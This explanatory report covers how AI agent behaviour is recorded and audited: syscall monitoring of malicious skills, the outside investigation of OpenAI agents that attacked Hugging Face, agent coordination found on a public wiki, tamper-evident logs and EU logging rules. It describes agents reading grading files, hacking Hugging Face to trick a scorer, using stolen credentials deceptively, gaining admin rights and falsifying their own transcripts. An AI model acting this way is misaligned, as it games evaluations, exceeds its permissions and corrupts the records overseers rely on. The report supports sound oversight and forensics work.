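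The researchers found no significant slowdown in twelve comparisons, four of them on the slowest tasks in the reliability and security tests. But with ten runs per condition, they could have detected only a large effect. In one security task, the median time was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without, and even this difference was not significant. Measurements of similar systems suggest a modest slowdown, averaging 2.9% for AgentSight and ranging from 1.9% to 8.4% for ActPlane. Bühler and colleagues don't report how much storage is needed, which a company would have to know if it wanted to keep every run.

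An auditor who may think of new rules later should keep the full log. For the security tests, AgentSpy used only Falco, a monitoring tool that normally reports just the calls that match a rule. A list of Falco's alerts wouldn't help someone search old runs for the backdoor.

### Runs that passed their tests

The same kind of record can show how an agent reached a correct answer. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 ordinary tasks three times with each of three models and reduced every run to a list of the commands, files and servers it used. They then examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed. In six of these, the agent had read the files used to grade it, and in two it had run the benchmark's own solution. In 14, at least one run had ignored some or all of the skill's files.

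A test of the final answer would miss these findings. A system-call record is good evidence for the first two, because opening a grading file or running a particular program is a specific event. Whether an activity was "unrelated to the task" is a matter of judgment. Two people decided this from the lists, and consulted the transcript when the agent's purpose was unclear.

### Blocking an attack or letting it finish

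AgentSpy raises alerts without blocking anything, so that the record includes every step an attack manages to take. A protective sandbox, which stops the first forbidden act, would have kept the user safe by blocking the citation script from opening the private key, but the record would not have shown where the key was going. Other people can use that address to block the server or look for other skills that contact it. Blocking can also change the rest of the run, because the agent learns that the action failed and may try something else.

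Blocking is still the right choice on a machine with real data. Letting an attack run gives an auditor more evidence, but it could expose the owner's keys. *AgentBound* (2025), earlier work by the same lead author, has tool servers declare the access they need and enforces those limits. ActPlane blocks forbidden actions in the kernel and tells the agent why, so an agent that only skipped the tests can run them and continue.

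Researchers who study conventional malware have long faced this conflict. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) first send all outgoing traffic to a dummy server, study what the program is trying to do, and then permit only the connections that it needs and that seem safe. They also mention a team that gave up part of its research because it couldn't find a safe way to let the malware communicate. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues reviewed 36 malware papers in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* and found that 71% described no containment precautions.

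AgentSpy's virtual machine protects the host, but its network rules only report connections, so anyone using it on a live attack has to supply false credentials and limit outgoing traffic separately. The virtual machine also has to withstand more when an examiner lets a skill finish than when the attack is stopped early, because the skill may gain root privileges inside it. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in Firecracker that could let a user with those privileges crash the program that runs the virtual machine or, under further conditions, run code on the host. Firecracker has a second barrier to contain code that escapes the virtual machine, but AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports a flaw in that too. Both flaws are reasons to patch promptly and to keep anything valuable off the host.

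*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's commands on a temporary copy of the file system and holds its outgoing requests while it checks the system calls against a policy. If the calls comply, Tether keeps the changes and forwards the requests; otherwise it discards both. In replays of recorded runs, it stopped all 344 attacks and interrupted 4.7% of harmless runs. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, with its default rules, stopped 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. The classifier missed attacks hidden in scripts, which the command alone doesn't reveal. However, the comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model.

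Tether can show an examiner more of an attack than a sandbox that stops at the first forbidden file. But a request that Tether holds and discards gets no reply, so the examiner won't see any step that depends on the attacker's server. AgentSpy's approach gives the better evidence for deciding whether to adopt a skill, provided the examiner has built the containment it requires.

### Whom the record has to trust

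Bühler and colleagues assume that the host's operating system, the agent program and its development kit can be trusted, and that the attacker controls only the skill. AgentSpy depends less on the agent program being trustworthy than this suggests, because it doesn't rely on what the agent reports. If Codex left a command out of its transcript, the command would still appear among the system calls. But the rules allow the agent program's normal activity, including connections to the model provider, so a malicious agent program could send a user's files over such a connection without breaking a network rule.

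A greater weakness is that AgentSpy's recording tools share a kernel with the agent. This works as long as the skill has only an ordinary user's permissions, but a skill that gained full control could switch the tools off. It should trigger the rule on privileges first, but AgentSpy copies the record to the host only when the run ends, so the attacker might have time to delete the alert. Rossow and colleagues advise running monitoring tools with higher privileges than the malware, ideally outside its virtual machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that an agent several times rewrote its own code after its attacks or attempts to copy itself failed, and the researchers put all their containment outside the virtual machine for that reason.

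This could plausibly happen with capable models, given that OpenAI's test agents gained root access in a virtual machine in July. Tether and ActPlane treat the agent as a possible attacker, but they also depend on the kernel. Whoever controls the host could also alter AgentSpy's record after it is collected, a problem that tamper-evident logs are meant to address.

### What system calls leave out

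An agent can open a file without looking at its contents, as when it searches a whole disk and opens every file on it, including secret ones. Such searches caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms, and Sistla and colleagues regard the problem as a basic limit of monitoring through system calls. A reviewer who finds that an agent opened a grading file should therefore check whether it opened many other files at the same time.

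Some harmful acts look normal in a record of system calls. If an agent is allowed to edit a program and inserts a security flaw, the system calls show an ordinary edit to a permitted file. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the runs in one collection and 22% in another could be judged only by reading content. An agent can also act through a program that is already running, such as a database. That program has its own user account, so rules tied to the agent's account might not cover what it does.

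The record also covers only what happens on the machine. Even with the traffic decrypted, it would not show whether the server's owner stored a stolen key, sold it or never noticed it.

An agent's reasons for acting are the hardest thing to infer from its system calls. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. The agent already had the correct data and made the upload to get a web address that it could cite as its source. AgentSpy would have flagged the connection, but a reviewer might well have suspected theft. To learn an agent's reasons, an auditor has to read its transcript.

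## How outside investigators read OpenAI's agent transcripts

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers read the transcripts of the agents involved, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board.

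The three investigators had OpenAI's own models do most of the reading, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens and three people could not have read them all in six days. OpenAI provided this model use for free. It was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, and METR took no other payment.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the misconduct.

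### How the sample was chosen

On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The sample is therefore useful for learning how the attack worked, but it can't show how many agents took part.

On the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. The investigators had written two drafts of their report before they got a fuller set of transcripts.

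For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule to select transcripts. It searched the test's runs from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address and handed over the 1,196 transcripts that contained it. Of these, 1,074 came from the unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators took another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them. They linked six more to an agent but not to an action, and could not link the last one to either.

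The investigators concluded from this that the agents in their sample produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts broke off early, and others had gaps where an agent's container had reset. Because the estimate rests on only 100 messages, the true share of traceable actions could be between about 86% and 97%.

The search and the check both start from the message board, so if an agent attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, its transcript would not be in the sample and the check would not reveal that it was missing. The investigators did find agents exchanging files through outside services. They think this was a small minority of the communication, but they judged that mostly from transcripts of agents that also used the board.

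### Language models as readers

The investigators ran twelve searches, which they called classifier sweeps, over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn a human. GPT-5.6 Sol read every part of every transcript, listed the passages that seemed to fit, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, went back to the transcripts where necessary, and wrote reports. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

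The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what some sweeps found. They tried to check the models' work but admit that they had to rely on it substantially.

The investigators caught several errors in the models' analysis. One model left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the mistake went unnoticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The models' accounts also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they were describing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. A model's write-up of the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second model review the write-up, and according to that review,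 the write-up might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

Such errors may matter little for a common behaviour, since misreading a few dozen of 700 cases doesn't change the overall picture, but they matter more for rare ones. The sweep for agents that tried to warn a human returned ten passages. Only three to six were real examples, and in all of those the agent only considered sending a warning. A person can easily discard a few false hits, but can't find the cases the model missed without reading the transcripts. Another sweep had missed examples that the investigators found by other means. Their finding that no agent alerted a human is therefore less certain than it sounds, though an agent that had sent a warning would probably have left other traces.

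A further problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they can't rule out that it did. They also worried that reading about agents that colluded might make the model more inclined to collude. They report using only OpenAI's models, though a model from another developer would have been an obvious choice to check at least a sample of the transcripts.

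The best checks on the models were those with a definite answer. A message either appears among an agent's commands or it doesn't, so a person can confirm a model's answer quickly. The investigators could also test the times that they assigned to the agents' actions. They needed these times to establish which agent had influenced which, but the transcripts gave only an approximate start and end. They therefore looked for steps at which an agent had happened to learn the time, for example from a web server's reply, and estimated the steps in between:

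t(i) = t(a) + (i − a) / (b − a) × (t(b) − t(a))

Here a and b are the numbers of two steps with known times, i is a step between them, and t is the time of a step. The formula assumes that every step took equally long. To test it, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, where the formula works best. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

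### What the transcripts established

The finding that about 1,200 agents took part in the message board is the firmest, because it rests largely on text searches and message tracing. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from a sweep that depends on a model's judgement. It includes agents that only looked for exposed Hugging Face logins and some that may have joined only briefly. There is still little doubt that most agents on the board joined the attack, since more than 90% of those that had been there for at least four hours when it began went on to take part.

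The transcripts also let the investigators follow how the agents were organised, which they could not have done from the messages alone. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

The agents' motive is one of the less certain findings. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three accounts of it. Hugging Face inferred from its own records that the agents wanted the test's solutions, which they apparently believed were stored there. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

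Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or runs for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels and think the two motives were often hard to separate.

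The agents' actions support the investigators' account better than the labels do. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. OpenAI's agreement is weaker evidence, because its own report drew partly on this investigation.

Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given its evidence. Its records showed agents downloading private datasets that contained solutions, and a thief who wanted the solutions would have done the same. Only the agents' written reasoning could have distinguished them from such a thief. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acts, as the restarts of Claude Mythos 5 showed, but here the agents often wrote things that made them look worse. They often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then carried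 on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

There were a few exceptions. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). The investigators found such cases rare, but their evidence that agents knew they were breaking the rules comes from an early reading of only 10 to 30 transcripts. That reading shows that this awareness was common but does not give a reliable percentage.

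On the seventh question, the investigators think the test did contribute. According to its makers, about 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the required way, and the agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that looked for a way to cheat. Outsiders can test part of this explanation without seeing OpenAI's transcripts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an experiment that ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers on an offline network. Half of them could not finish their task because the key they needed had supposedly gone to another agent. The experiment reproduced the first step of the incident, in which stuck agents ask for help over a channel that nobody gave them, but it could not reproduce the later steps, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems.

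### When agents can change the record

Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents had shown an interest in doing so. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, but the incident's investigators later had to rely on the same transcripts.

The investigators learned of these falsifications only on their third visit, after an earlier sweep for deception had missed them. All the examples they found were obvious tests. They argue that if agents had done something more ambitious, there would probably also be moderately severe cases, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it depends on readers that had already missed the simple cases. The investigators also found no sign of agents manipulating their written reasoning to fool the scorer, which helps because the findings about motive rest mainly on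 that reasoning.

If an agent can influence the record of its own actions, an investigator needs a second record that it can't influence. The message board partly served as that record. An agent could alter its own transcript, but its messages were also on the board and in the transcripts of the agents that had read them. However, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators think significant changes to the board are unlikely but can't rule them out.

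*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) concludes that companies should store evidence of each record outside the system as soon as the record is made, so that later edits can be detected. This is the idea behind tamper-evident logs. But if an agent falsifies a result before the log receives it, the log will preserve the false version. To discover that, someone has to compare the transcript with a record made out of the agent's reach, such as a log of network traffic kept outside the virtual machine.

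### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face had a separate record of the attack in its own systems' logs. In its post of 16 July, it said it had used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days. In a later account quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face put the number of actions at 17,600 and said that reconstructing them by hand was impractical, with thousands of failed attempts hiding the successful ones.

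Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

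Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them a version without its filters for cyberattacks. Most attack victims can't count on such help. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves.

GLM-5.2 also turned out to be unrelated to the attackers, another advantage that Hugging Face could not have known about when it chose the model. However, Hugging Face's July post gives no error rate for the analysis and describes no checks like the tracing of messages, so it is hard to judge how accurate the reconstruction was.

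Hugging Face's investigation could establish what the intruder had done to its systems, but not who had sent it or why. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, but relied on the timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in.

### Traces on public websites

Other outsiders worked from what agents had left on the open web, without transcripts or server logs. In late August 2026, a group including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd was searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on the German wiki for programmers where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another.

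A wiki is a good source because it keeps dated copies of its pages. Willison's timeline starts with lists of links on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the site on 2 June, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves.

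It is harder to prove whose agents they were. Many identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone who edits a wiki can do that. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Many other companies use it too, so this mainly suggests a common source. Much stronger evidence came from organisations with their own records. *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026), an analysis of the 23,547 different web addresses in the edits, reports that the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose address was among them, confirmed that OpenAI's agents had interacted with its site. The same analysis checked the wiki's dates against link-shortening services' records. In 80.6% of cases, someone had created the short link no more than ten minutes before it first appeared on the wiki. OpenAI has since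 acknowledged the activity.

Evidence from other sites is weaker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, but much of it was unconfirmed and the operator was mostly unknown. This kind of search can find only what agents post in public and nobody deletes, but it has the great advantage of not needing a company's permission.

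### Terms of access

Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI set the terms. It limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. That left out the first message boards in May, the wiki, the training of the research model, and the days up to 19 July when agents broke further into OpenAI's network. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's security measures or its handling of the incident. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. But the public might not have learned of the wiki if volunteers had not found it.

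OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted over a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They state that, except where they say so, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, which readers cannot check. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although they noticed no sign of redaction.

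Critics objected that an investigation on these terms isn't truly independent, because a company that dislikes the result can decline to invite investigators next time. Some wanted a law giving investigators powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes, so that AI companies would have to open their records after a serious incident. After the discovery of the wiki, Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had asked whether the case proved that requirements need to be mandatory rather than voluntary.

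METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting outsiders in. They say that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, but that they stand by their conclusions. They also argue that voluntary access is valuable. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still going on, and nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth.

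The history of the sample supports both sides. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions from what they had seen, and OpenAI twice invited them back and provided more data, though it had no legal duty to do so. But the first set of transcripts was missing most of the attack, and if OpenAI had refused to provide more, the investigators could only have said so in their report. Compulsory powers would matter most for the subjects OpenAI kept out of scope, since better analysis can't make up for records a company doesn't hand over.

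Shortly before this investigation began, METR set out what a full one would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to keep a systematic record of incidents of agent misbehaviour, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers. In a full investigation, investigators would need to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months. The table compares the access METR asked for with what the investigators got in August.

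| Access METR wants | Access in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of the message board's activity in one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

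The gap in the first row may be the most serious. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could not restart a run with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, to test whether the reasons the agents gave influenced what they did.

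## Tamper-evident logs and the EU's record-keeping rules

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face couldn't be sure that nobody had altered the records they were reading. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect a changed entry, though it doesn't prevent the change.

### A chain of fingerprints

These logs rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

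h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here H is the hash function, e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose a log has three entries and somebody later rewrites the second to hide a theft. The fingerprints in the table are invented and have only four characters, while SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character ones.

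| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Text after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the customer list | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Sent the list to an unknown server | a94f | Saved the list in the project folder | 03b8 |
| 3 | Finished the task | 52d0 | Unchanged | e617 |

A reader who recomputes the chain gets 03b8 for the second entry, but the log still has a94f, so something has changed. A more careful forger would replace a94f with 03b8. The third entry's fingerprint would then no longer match, because it was computed from a94f. If the forger replaces that fingerprint too, the log is consistent again, and no check of the log alone will reveal the change.

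### Why an outsider must hold the latest fingerprint

Anyone who controls a log, including its owner, can recompute it in this way. The forgery fails only if somebody else has kept the original last fingerprint, 52d0. That person doesn't need a copy of the entries, because they can recompute the chain from whatever log the owner presents and compare the result with 52d0. The same comparison reveals whether the owner has cut the log short. Checking the chain alone would miss this, because the first two entries form a consistent chain by themselves.

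Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log's owner is completely untrustworthy. The owner must hand over new fingerprints of the log often, because anything logged since the last handover can still be rewritten. Auditors must also compare the fingerprints they receive. Otherwise the owner could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor, which is known as forking. Crosby and Wallach therefore want either the programs that submit entries to pass each new fingerprint to auditors immediately, or the owner to publish it where everyone gets the same one. At least one auditor must be honest, and someone must do the checks.

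### Proving one entry with a tree

A chain is inconvenient when a dispute concerns a single entry, because the owner has to supply a fingerprint for every later entry to prove that the disputed one belongs to the chain. Crosby and Wallach put the size of this proof at 800 MB for a random entry in a log of 80 million, compared with 3 KB for their own prototype. The 800 MB comes from an average of 40 million later entries, each with a 20-byte fingerprint.

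The prototype uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. With four entries:

root = H(H(a₁, a₂), H(a₃, a₄)), where aᵢ = H(eᵢ)

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the owner supplies e₃, a₄ and the combined fingerprint H(a₁, a₂). A reader who already has the root computes a₃ from e₃, combines it with a₄, combines the result with H(a₁, a₂), and checks that the final result matches the root. The owner doesn't have to disclose the other three entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for a log of 80 million entries needs 27 fingerprints, or 540 bytes. The rest of the 3 KB is presumably the entry itself and the labels the prototype adds for searching.

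A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. With a chain, an auditor would have to go through every entry between the two versions. The tree makes frequent audits practical, which matters because audits catch forked logs. Crosby and Wallach report that, on a desktop computer from 2007, the prototype added 1,750 entries a second and produced about 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries.

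### False and missing entries

Chains and trees can show that an entry hasn't changed since the log received it, but not that the entry was true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program could submit "garbage". Some of OpenAI's agents did something similar when they falsified their own transcripts.

Chains and trees also can't show that the log is complete, because all the fingerprints still match if an action never produced an entry. A chained log of tool calls, for instance, would omit most of what a skill's scripts do. Chaining a record of system calls like AgentSpy's as well would fill much of this gap.

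### A flight recorder for agents

Many logging tools for agents don't protect entries against later changes. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that the descriptions of the tracing systems it compared mention no tamper evidence or signatures, so anyone relying on a trace has to trust whoever holds it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that does protect its entries. Each entry covers one action, such as a tool call, and records what the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also contains fingerprints of the agent's software and of any skills it had loaded, so an auditor could tell which version of a skill was in use even if the publisher has since replaced it. The system leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers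 may forbid logging it. This omission would have been a serious loss in the Hugging Face investigation, where the reasoning was the main evidence of the agents' motive.

The recorder chains the entries, builds a tree over each batch (100 entries in most of the tests), and publishes a 32-byte fingerprint of the batch on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The threat model is an attacker who takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes, reorders or forks the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no guarantees about entries written after the takeover. Unpublished entries are also exposed, which at one event a second means up to 100 seconds of history.

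Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a batch for publication. Based on measured usage and assumed prices, publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Nearly all the test data was synthetic, and the real agent runs contained only 38 events.

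The full system detected every change in the tests. A chain alone missed every fork and any change to the last entry, but caught everything else. This result overstates the protection a chain alone gives, because the simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later fingerprints. An attacker who controlled the machine could recompute them, and the changes would then be undetectable without an outside copy of the chain.

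A blockchain is one way to keep fingerprints outside the owner's control, but most operators probably don't need one. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits, and that parties who agree on a neutral log or time-stamping service may find that cheaper, but they didn't test these alternatives. A blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. A skill marketplace that wanted to protect its test records could instead send each day's fingerprint to an outside auditor.

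The paper lists six gaps. The most serious is that actions that bypass the recorder leave no entry. The recorder also can't restore lost contents from a fingerprint, and an operator can delay publication to gain time to make changes.

### Receipts from the service the agent called

Another approach is to have software sign a receipt for each tool call. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes this form:

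R = ⟨id, tool, H(arguments), H(result), t, σ⟩

Here t is the time and σ is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The receipt's value depends on who holds that key. In this design, a component between the agent and its environment signs the receipts, and an operator who controls that component can sign false ones.

In Sello, the protocol in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that the agent calls signs instead. An email provider, for example, would sign a receipt for each request it got from the agent, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public tree-based log. Independent witnesses also sign the log's root. In the threat model, the attacker may control both the agent and the machines it runs on, but not the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key. At least one of the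 services must also be honest.

Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. A receipt is 467 bytes long. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds.

Such receipts would be good evidence in a dispute about a payment or a deleted account. Hugging Face's server logs played a similar role in the investigation of OpenAI's agents. Receipts would help much less against a malicious skill, since an attacker's server wouldn't issue them and a script that deletes local files doesn't call a service. Even the leak from Claude Cowork, which went through Anthropic's servers, might not have produced a receipt that the victim could find, because Sello encrypts each receipt for the owner named in the agent's login token, and the upload used the attacker's key.

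Figuera admits that if an agent avoids participating services, its log is empty, just like that of an agent that did nothing. A service could also collude with the operator, or the public log could return only some of the matching receipts, and each returned receipt would still pass every check. The most immediate problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and none had adopted Sello when Figuera described it in May.

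Secure hardware might help with missing entries. *AI Identity* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that protect the code and data inside them. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program running there. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the program that relays tool calls in such an area, so that outsiders could check that the operator hadn't switched off the recording. They leave this for future work and note that a stolen hardware key would defeat it. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), adapting this hardware to language models is a significant engineering challenge, partly because of the memory the models need. A program that only relays tool calls is much smaller, so it should be easier to protect.

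### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

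The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The text lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

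Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page describes a similar duty for deployers. Both must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. If a hiring tool runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor would probably hold most of the logs, and the customer would have to keep only those it controls.

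None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

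### No requirement to make changes detectable

None of the three articles requires protection against alteration, so they allow a company to keep its logs in an ordinary file that any administrator can edit. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may lead companies to protect their logs from intruders, but that wouldn't help a regulator detect changes made by the company itself.

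The Omnibus does give companies a reason not to falsify records. For many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office can inspect the company's premises, copy its records, order it to retain data, and fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Critics of OpenAI's voluntary investigation wanted powers like these, although the AI Office may use them only to enforce the Act. The office could fine a company for altered logs only if it discovered the alteration, which would be much easier if an outsider held a fingerprint of the logs.

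### Skill testers and coding agents

These duties would not normally apply to a skill tester or coding agent, because Annex III doesn't list checking skills for malware or writing ordinary software. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as user assistance or automation, is also not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, which isn't a listed use either.

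However, the classification depends on what a system is for, so the same agent would need logs if a company sold it to rank job applicants. A customer who adapts a general agent to that purpose can become its provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties, and installing a skill for ranking applicants might conceivably count as adapting it.

### Full logs and personal data

A full log helps investigators, but it would also be valuable to a thief because it may contain every password the agent read and every customer email it opened. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because records with user data need explicit rules on retention and access. Test runs can mostly avoid the problem by using fake credentials or markers, but agents in actual use need real data.

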